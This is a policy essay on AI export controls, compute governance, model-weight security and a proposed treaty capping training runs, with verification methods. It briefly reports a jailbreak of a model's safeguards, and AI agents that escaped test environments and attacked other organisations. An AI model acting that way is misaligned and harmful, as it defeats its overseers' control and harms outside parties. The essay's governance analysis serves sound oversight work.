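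The same countries can use similar restrictions for different purposes. During the Korean War, CoCom's members ran a stricter regime for China, called ChinCom. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, describes ChinCom's purpose as more punitive than CoCom's because it was a direct response to China's part in the war.

### Did CoCom work, and would it work on China?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging for the controls on China. One is that control lists grow, because civilian and military technology overlap, governments add items after each crisis, and officials find it safer to keep a control than to drop it. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that were sold in ordinary shops. The United States began its controls on China with individual firms such as Huawei. It extended them to the chip industry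 in 2022, added licensing requirements for another 43 countries in October 2023, and added advanced memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment in December 2024. As the list grows, officials have to judge more licence applications and allies stand to lose more trade.

The second lesson is that some technology gets through despite controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machines that made submarine propellers quieter. Toshiba refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

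The Soviet Union made poor use of much of the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Lind and Mastanduno think this inefficiency held the Soviets back more than CoCom did. They think China will be harder to restrain because its companies are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology.

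Their third lesson concerns allies. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The alliance quarrelled even under the easier conditions of the Cold War. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies' dealings with the Soviet Union, and European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts anyway. In a shorter essay, *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude that the realistic goal is to slow China's technological rise. They want every expansion of restrictions beyond the true chokepoints to have a clear end date or review.

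Galeev and Sastry read the same history more favourably and write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they also describe its enforcement as weak and suggest that its results were mixed. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-targeted controls can be powerful without being perfect. It also disputes that controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing has been putting billions of dollars into its chip industry since 2014. One analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says that controls impose a large extra cost on China's AI development even at the present level of smuggling.

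Estimates of CoCom's effect are inconclusive. In 1978 a former head of the Pentagon's export-control effort credited controls on electronics with contributing to a lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But according to a summary from the Hoover Institution, even studies designed to find the controls' effect on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence that it was large. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a delay of a few years is a good result if the aim was to slow a rival but not if it was to stop the rival from becoming a military peer.

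Researchers also disagree about when controls have the most effect. Lind and Mastanduno think chokepoint controls work best early, before the target adapts. Broadberry and Harrison describe a model in which the effect comes late. At first the target lives off its stocks and takes supplies from civilians, so its fighting power holds up. The shortage begins to hurt the military only when these reserves run down. If that model is right, China's stockpiling of chips in 2023 would be little evidence of whether the controls will eventually work. Which account fits China probably depends on whether it can build adequate replacements before its imported chips become obsolete.

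### Purposes that are particular to AI

Unlike CoCom's controls, restrictions meant to prevent misuse usually have no known adversary, because the person who would use a model to attack a water system could be anyone, including a citizen of the country that imposes the restriction. They can also fail with less leakage than a chip control would, because one person with access may be enough to cause the harm.

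Some restrictions aim to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The danger comes from the system itself, largely regardless of who builds it, so these restrictions would have to bind domestic developers as well as foreign ones. This is why the proposals by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis for halting dangerous AI activities cover training and inference in general.

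Protecting trade secrets mainly benefits the company that owns them. A company that blocks distillation of its models is defending its investment, though a government may support it to preserve the country's lead in AI. Restrictions on Chinese models in American government offices are meant instead to protect the government's own data from those models.

### What would get the measure lifted?

Researchers usually identify a measure's purpose from official statements. Thomas Biersteker, who studies sanctions, told Canadian parliamentarians that his team does this and then assesses coercion, constraint and signalling separately, according to openparliament.ca. The method is systematic, but it depends on officials being candid. When stated and real aims may differ, it helps to ask what would persuade whoever imposed the measure to lift it.

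When a restriction ends can help identify its purpose. A government that wants a concession should lift the restriction when it gets one, while a government that wants to constrain a rival has no reason to lift it as long as the rivalry lasts. A restriction against misuse should end when safeguards improve, or when the dangerous ability is so common that withholding it no longer helps. A company protecting a secret can stop restricting access once competitors know the secret. Restrictions meant as signals are the hardest to identify this way, because they achieve their purpose as soon as people notice them.

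In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. By the lifting test, the H20 restriction was therefore at least partly coercive. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that some of the measures each side took that year served only as bargaining leverage. CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes a broader change in export controls, from a narrow security tool to an instrument of trade policy, that is still under way.

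The test can mislead, though. The administration may have wanted to hold back Chinese AI but wanted the minerals more. A government can also drop a measure because of a lawsuit, lobbying or cost, none of which reveals why it imposed the measure. The test is more informative when someone asks the restrictor in advance to name a condition for lifting the restriction, and then sees whether meeting it is enough.

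The June directive is harder to interpret. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic said that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests the aim was to prevent misuse. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that, when the directive was first relaxed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners. But *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5* (Küsters) argues that every leading model is vulnerable to jailbreaks to some extent, and that the directive was more of a geopolitical signal than a necessary security measure. The directive's 18-day duration is consistent with either aim. Preventing misuse seems the better-supported explanation because it matches both the reported trigger and the stated reason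 for the first exemptions, but those reasons come from the parties themselves.

### How a licence requirement became an export ban

Even the instrument can be coded wrongly. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* classifies the June directive as an "Export ban", but Harvard Law Review and lawyers at Mayer Brown both describe a licence requirement. An overview page from Digital Policy Alert shows that its database has a code for export licensing requirements, but staff gave the directive the same code as China's outright prohibition on exports to the 20 Japanese entities.

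The mistake is understandable, because the database entry relies on Anthropic's June 12 announcement, which described an order to suspend access, and Bloomberg didn't publish the letter until June 16. Some lawyers also called it a ban, as in ICTRecht's *Export ban on Mythos and Fable 5*. The code describes the immediate effect fairly well, since a licence requirement works like a ban until someone gets a licence. But it is misleading about what could happen next, because Anthropic could apply for permission, and the department could let partners back in by declaring that they no longer needed a licence. Anyone using the database to compare how often governments ban AI exports outright would count one extra ban.

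The entry also gives the regulated activity as "ML and AI development", which reasonably describes Anthropic's industry. But the directive stopped people from using finished models, so a reader who took the field as a description of what was restricted might wrongly classify the directive as a restriction on training.

Evenett and Fritz (2021) argued that researchers who map digital trade policy should record a measure's attributes instead of sorting measures by form. That would help here because a coder could record the legal instrument and its practical severity separately. Categories also change after the coding is done. Sancho reports that when Global Trade Alert introduced ten new types of trade measure, its staff examined 2,329 entries and reclassified 2,044 (88%). Most of these changes separated measures that the old scheme had lumped together, rather than correcting coders' mistakes.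 Anyone counting measures by type would have got different totals before and after the reclassification.

The table below describes each restriction's legal or technical instrument, not its practical effect. It gives no direction for company rules because they usually apply to customers in every country. Purposes marked as inferred are judgements based on a measure's design and context.

| Category | Measure | Direction | Selectivity | Instrument | Purpose |
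|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Domestic; inbound for foreign developers | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Threshold duty | Preventing misuse and loss of control |
| Training | US reporting duty of 2023 (revoked) | Domestic | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Threshold duty | Informing the government about powerful models (inferred) |
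| Export | US review of H200 sales to China, from January 2026 | Outbound | Destination, chip performance and end user | Licence requirement, case by case | Constraining China's AI capabilities (inferred) |
| Export | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 (revoked) | Outbound, but also covering foreigners inside the US | Nationality; two named models | Licence requirement, imposed by letter | Preventing misuse (inferred); signalling, according to Küsters |
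| Inference | Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, 2026 | Inbound | One named developer; civilian agencies and their contractors | Ban, with exceptions on request | Protecting government data |
| Inference | Moonshot's commercial terms for Kimi K3 | None | Companies that sell access to hosted models and have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months | Contract term | Earning revenue (inferred) |
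| Capability | Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | None | Subject of the request; vetted partners exempt from some filters | Technical lock | Preventing misuse |
| Capability | Fable 5's distillation filter | None | Requests that appear to be aimed at distillation | Technical lock | Protecting trade secrets |

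## What changes when the restricted thing can be copied?

Some restrictions apply to objects, such as chips, that only one owner can have at a time, while others apply to files, such as model weights, that any number of people can have at once. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* notes that American export law treats physical and intangible exports alike. But customs officers can inspect a crate of chips at the border and can't do the same with a file. A breach also has very different consequences for files than for objects. Economists developed most of the vocabulary for this difference long before large AI models existed.

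### Rivalry and excludability

Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private and collective consumption goods in 1954. Bread is a private good because a loaf that one person eats is gone for everyone else. An outdoor circus is a collective good because many people can watch the same performance. Economists call bread rival and the circus non-rival. Critics objected that most of what governments provide falls between the two, such as a highway, which serves each driver worse as more drivers join it. Samuelson agreed that he had described two extremes.

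Excludability is a separate property. A good is excludable if its owner can, at reasonable cost, keep other people from using it. Textbooks define a public good as both non-rival and non-excludable, a definition that Hammond credits to Richard Musgrave. In 1965 James Buchanan described goods that are non-rival but excludable, which economists now call club goods. Marciano (2021) explains in *James Buchanan* that the members of a swimming pool, for example, share its cost and keep out anyone who hasn't paid. A commercial AI model fits this description fairly well, since many customers' fees pay for one expensive training run and people without an account can't use the model.

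Romer (1990) pointed out in *Endogenous Technological Change* that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A computer program is nonrival, but encryption or a law against copying can make its code excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, because only one car fits in it, but it is not practically excludable, because guarding it would cost more than the space is worth. A government can therefore make model weights more excludable with security rules or criminal penalties, but it cannot make them rival by law.

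The main things that AI restrictions act on fall in different places on the two scales.

| Item | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, by whoever has them |
| Rented compute | Yes | Yes, by the cloud provider |
| Weights on the developer's servers | No | Yes, while security holds |
| Published weights | No | No |
| API access | Partly | Yes, by the provider |
| Algorithms | No | While they stay secret; afterwards only through patents |
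| Outputs | No | Until the provider delivers them |

Weights appear twice because one leak can move them from one row to the next. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors gave trained models a single excludability rating, "medium", which is reasonable as an average but does not show this sudden change.

API access is only partly rival. Customers don't use up the model, but each answer takes up chip time, so heavy use can slow the service for everyone. Customers can copy the answers freely, and a competitor who collects enough of them can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training another model on them, which is called distillation.

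Algorithms are the hardest to classify, because some are trade secrets and others are in published papers. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), which explains the work that won Romer a share of that year's economics prize, gives the Pythagorean theorem as an example of an idea that it is practically impossible to stop anyone from using. It is similarly hard to stop anyone from using most published methods for training models.

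### The argument for restricting compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms. One of their four reasons is that compute is detectable, because data centres big enough to train a large model are hard to hide. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the largest class (above roughly 100 megawatts) existed in 2023. Another reason is that compute is excludable. A hacker who breaks into a data centre loses access to the chips once the owner notices, whereas a hacker who has copied a file keeps it.

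Compute is also quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and look up their specifications. Few companies supply it, and Nvidia alone had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties. It rates a trained model "high" only for the small number of suppliers, and "low" for detectability and quantifiability.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reviews several developments that have since weakened this argument. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Researchers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over several clusters, so a large run may no longer need one conspicuous building. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and helped write the proposals for halting dangerous AI activities,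 so he is looking for ways control could fail.

Chips are still easy to count, but the count is a weaker guide than it was to the ability of the AI systems they can produce. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. After two years, the same ability would take 1/9 of the original compute at the low estimate and 1/3,600 at the high one. A regulator who sets a compute threshold has to guess where in that range the true rate lies. Reasoning models make this harder, because they also gain ability from the compute their users use after training.

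Sastry and colleagues anticipated some of this. The limits they listed for their approach include algorithmic progress, smuggling, and specialised models that need little compute but could still be dangerous. The concentration of suppliers seems to have held up best. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

### What one leak does

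Suppose an embargo is meant to keep a country from buying a million chips, but smugglers get 5% of them through. The country has 50,000 chips, so the embargo still denies it 95% of the computing power it wanted. To bring in another 50,000, the smugglers have to pay the same costs and take the same risks again. If officials find the route and close it, the embargo still achieves most of its purpose.

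A 5% leak matters more when the restricted thing is a file, because one successful theft is enough to release all of it. Suppose thieves make 100 attempts to steal a model's weights and the developer's security stops each attempt with a probability of 95%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the weights almost certainly get out. To have an even chance of stopping all 100, the security would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent, since one unpatched flaw may let in several thieves and one alert employee may stop several, but security that usually works, which is good enough for chips, may still be close to useless for weights.

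Copying is also quick. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and a line that carries 10 gigabits a second can move that much data in a little over 13 minutes. If everyone who had the file passed it to one more person in each round at that speed, ten rounds would turn one copy into 1,024 in about two and a quarter hours. A developer can slow down the first transfer. If it limited its outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, stealing the file would take more than nine days, and someone might notice. It can't slow down later transfers, because they don't use its connection.

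The harm from the leak depends on who gets the file. A government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. If it does, the restriction has failed against that government but still works against other adversaries. If the thief publishes the weights, the restriction fails against everyone who can download them. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread when only a limited group has the file, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

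The same problem arises if a developer agrees to delete a model. An inspector can watch a crusher destroy 50,000 chips and count them, but to verify that weights were deleted, the inspector would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere. This is harder because developers ordinarily run many copies of the weights on different chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions. The developer may also want to keep a copy, and could extract it from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", and says that a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted a model even if it had.

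He therefore classes creating and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, help substantially in building one that could, or be modified to do either. He rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse, though he says very wide proliferation might be irreversible in practice.

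Leaked weights lose some of their value over time as developers release better models, and a thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal again. This helps when the restriction is meant to preserve a lead, but not much when it is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, since a model that can help cause that harm today will still be able to when it is out of date.

### A copied model still needs chips

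Romer's model of production gives the main reason a leak of weights is not a total loss. He wrote output as F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs, such as a design, and X for rival ones, such as factories and workers. A firm that builds a second identical factory and doubles its workforce can double its output with the same design. More generally, F(A, λX) = λF(A, X) for any multiple λ.

A thief gets a stolen model's weights almost for nothing, but the work the model can do is still proportional to the resources used to run it, mainly chips and electricity. A country with 50,000 smuggled chips could get about a twentieth as much work out of the model as it could with a million. A chip embargo therefore still limits the use of a model after the restriction on its weights has failed.

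But running a single copy takes very few chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and that a single cluster of only a few can then run it. A terabyte of weights would just fit in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. At the prices Chinese buyers were paying in October 2026, such a server costs about $900,000, which is a lot of money for a lone criminal but not for a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

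The 50,000 smuggled chips would make up 6,250 such servers, each running its own copy, and their number falls within Barnett's range for training a frontier model from scratch. An embargo that denies a country 95% of the chips it wants can greatly limit its AI industry and still fail to prevent even one dangerous training run, because a run depends on the absolute number of chips that get through.

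Running a model at scale takes far more hardware than running one copy. If about half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents went to inference at the end of 2025, the company used about 850,000 of them to run its models, more than eight times the upper end of Barnett's range for training. Sastry and colleagues say that serving all of a model's users generally takes many times the compute of training it, while one user can do a lot with much less.

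Scarce chips offer more protection against harms that grow with the amount of use. A country that wants AI to do the work of millions of office employees, or to process intelligence on a national scale, needs many chips however it got the weights. The same is probably true of using a model to automate AI research, which Barnett worries could bring rapid progress through inference alone.

Other harms may need very little computation. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The design is a file, so someone could compute it once on a few chips and share it with anyone. They add that developers can often shrink a large model to run on more ordinary hardware.

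Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, since restricting their use afterwards would mean finding and monitoring even small clusters. This seems right for harms that a single copy could cause, but less convincing as a general rule. Governments that mainly worry about a rival's economic or military strength can achieve much of their aim by limiting how many chips the rival has, even after a model leaks.

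### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control exports of something anyone could copy. Until the late 1990s, it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence to send it abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes two aims. The controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes it harder for intelligence agencies to read intercepted messages. They were also meant to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to show officials what they wanted to sell. Senior intelligence officials accepted that, even with the controls, the agencies would become less able to read such messages in the long run.

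From 1992, companies could export mass-market software under more lenient rules if they limited its encryption to 40-bit keys for messages and public keys of at most 512 bits for exchanging those keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer testing a million a second can try them all in under 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use at home, takes about 3×10^26 times as long to search. There were exceptions for banking products, American-controlled companies abroad could generally get licences for stronger software, and imports were unrestricted.

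Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without a licence. Phil Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) had circulated worldwide on the internet, and the government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. New rules at the end of that year still controlled encryption code in electronic form but exempted printed books, as Karn (1997) pointed out to a mailing list of cryptographers in *Machine readable form*. Zimmermann's company used this exemption. Hoffman (2020), who worked there at the time, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that he and the company's lawyers decided to publish the complete source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read.

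The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported in 1997 that activists had bought the 12 volumes, 6,000 pages in all, and taken them to Norway, where they began scanning them back into electronic form. Their organiser said that the company had no part in the scanning. The same article mentions that the finished program had already turned up on a server in the Netherlands, so Europeans didn't need the book to get it, although people often tell the story of the scanning as the moment when the controls failed. The book gave Europeans a copy that nobody had exported illegally.

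Courts also ruled against the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, learned that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed with him that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of appeal judges also ruled for him in 1999, with one dissent. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

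By then few people outside the intelligence agencies defended the policy. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had urged the government to promote the wide use of encryption. In 1998 a group of enthusiasts built a machine for $250,000 that could break even a 56-bit key. The government widened the exceptions in 1999 to cover more users, including online shops and health care, and in January 2000 it changed the rules so that companies could stop making weakened browsers for export.

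Many servers and browsers still supported export-grade encryption years after the rules ended, because removing old options from software is tedious and can break things. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker trick a browser and a server into falling back on 512-bit keys. The flaws affected Americans as well as foreigners, even though the US government had intended the weak version only for foreigners.

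The controls didn't keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, since such a person could download PGP. But most people use whatever comes with their computer, and for much of the 1990s, the encryption that came with computers outside the United States was weak. If the aim was delay, the controls probably achieved some, but it is hard for outsiders to know how much intelligence that delay produced.

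### Where hosted models differ

Open-weight models are in much the same position as PGP. Reddie writes that nobody can practically contain them once a developer has published them, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why American agencies had until then imposed only narrow ones. She thinks hardware controls also bring limited benefits, even when the government carries them out well.

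Even when a model's weights are open, the hardware needed to run it can help restrict access. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so anyone with a copy could use it, but the largest models need a server that few individuals can afford. This barrier is lower for smaller models and will fall as hardware improves.

The comparison does not hold for hosted models, because the customer never receives the weights. A browser with 128-bit encryption was a file on the customer's disk, and nobody could take it back if it reached the wrong country. The Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that access to a hosted model can be "monitored, reconfigured, limited, or revoked" after the customer has started using it, whereas even a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it.

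The clearest example came after the June 2026 directive, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide and later restored them. No official in 1997 could have done either with PGP. The directive had far too broad an effect, but it wasn't ineffective in the way Cremean expected software controls to be, because the software had not been distributed.

The Chicago Policy Review article predicts that the United States will use this power to offer different countries different versions of the same models, and says it might keep the most powerful ones for domestic use. Such "export-grade" models would somewhat resemble the weakened browsers of the 1990s, but a provider can withdraw a weaker hosted version from its own servers without waiting for millions of people to update their software, so it needn't leave old weaknesses in place for 15 years.

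Revoking access is effective only while the provider keeps the weights secure, and customers can keep every answer they have already received. Revoking access too often or too unpredictably may also encourage allies to build their own models or turn to Chinese ones. A customer who can switch to an open-weight model after losing access faces only the difference in ability between the two models and the trouble of moving.

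## Can training be restricted, and what would reveal a breach?

The training rules now in force in the European Union and the United States let developers train models of any size but impose duties on those who train the largest ones. A developer breaches these duties by failing to report a model or manage its risks, and a regulator who finds out late can still require the developer to do both. Some researchers want governments to ban large training runs instead. The run itself would then be the breach, and someone would have to notice it before it finished, because nobody can reliably recall a model once copies exist.

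### Duties for the largest models

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls into the EU AI Act's strictest class if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can therefore include a dangerous model that took little computation to train. It must also amend the computation threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

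According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. From the moment the model crosses the threshold, the developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and these extra duties end if the Commission agrees.

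The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model with access to its source code, and finally require changes or have the developer withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and up to 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. The powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

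The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions aren't enough. It may not have the staff to do much more. In May, Christoph described the unit responsible for the largest models as small, and cited a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

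An early test concerns models that escaped before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer has to tell the Commission that it is building a very large model, but the Commission has little say over the training.

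The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. No model in use had crossed that threshold when Hooker (2024) examined the rule in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it had covered many models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 later took about five times as many operations as the old threshold.

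California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in 2027.

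All these rules rely on developers to report their own computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check a reported figure, or to check that a developer had declared every run. European officials can compare a reported figure with energy use, because developers must keep records of both the computation and the energy that training took. A figure far too low for the electricity used would be a warning sign. A developer who declared nothing would be harder to catch, and a regulator would probably have to depend on whistleblowers, cloud companies' records or the performance of the finished model.

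### A proposal to forbid large runs

Proposals for a ban date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think that building it with current methods could lead to human extinction. The agreement would delay its development until researchers know how to control it, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

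The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and try to bring in every other country. A technical body would run it day to day.

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and smaller runs do not. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computation as the cap allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above it. They chose a low cap because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms would make a model trained at the cap more capable by the time an agreement began. To get permission, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an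 approved list.

**Registered data centres.** Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would register each chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, though a small firm might have to move its chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

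**Chip tracking.** Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop producing AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction, so no one could account for missing chips just by saying they had broken.

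**Workload checks.** Operators could keep running existing models, but would have to declare what their chips were doing and accept continuous checks. If inspectors couldn't be confident that a site was free of prohibited training, its chips would have to be switched off.

**Limits on research.** The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, helps spread it across unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They estimate attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000.

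Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first. If those failed, other members could take further steps to disrupt the project.

### What an inspector could observe

A secret training run is easier to detect if it uses a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and say that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

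Under the favourable conditions that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they could break the cap only very slowly. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days, and one of 100 chips in about four months. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $31 million, which a medium-sized company could easily afford.

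The cap therefore depends on finding clusters much smaller than those easily seen from outside. To find them, governments can also require owners to register their chips, check distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. These methods work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but they don't help much when the government is hiding them. Scher and colleagues admit that bringing chips into declared sites may not give a rival enough confidence in that case, so they would add espionage, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

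Arms-control negotiators have sometimes left out what they couldn't verify. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres, and Scher and colleagues consider a version that would cover only those for the first few weeks. The drawback is that governments would have time to hide smaller clusters.

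Inspectors inside a declared data centre need to work out what its chips are doing, and the simplest clue is electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar pattern, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as electricity use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, the operators in that test weren't trying to deceive anyone, and researchers haven't systematically tested the method against operators who are.

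Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so chips joined by slow cables can run a model but can't easily train a large one. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. For training, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals, and an inspector would rerun the steps between two saved versions. Researchers have not yet made this secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

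### How ready the technology is

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated many of these measures "high" (no technological hurdle remains), "medium" (real use would take significant effort) or "low" (no working prototype exists). In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a different scale, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The table compares the measures that matter most for training.

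| Mechanism | Barnett and colleagues | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Currently deployable |
| Tracking chips through the supply chain | High | Near-term for a chip registry |
| Monitoring workloads from outside the chip | High | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against deceptive ones |
| Confirming a chip's location remotely | Low | Near-term with software; requires R&D with tamper-resistant hardware |
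| Counting or blocking computation on the chip itself | Low | Requires R&D |
| Making a run depend on several governments' cryptographic approval | Not rated | Speculative |

The two assessments mostly agree. In both, people can inspect buildings now, but chips that report on themselves are years away. The assessments differ mainly on location, partly because they define the category differently. Barnett and colleagues rated secure hardware features, while the later paper separately rates a software method that times how long a chip takes to respond to a server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server.

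A meter on the chip would be the most direct way to enforce a limit on computation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. It argues that a meter that can be defeated is acceptable as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find later, which is how nuclear inspectors use seals.

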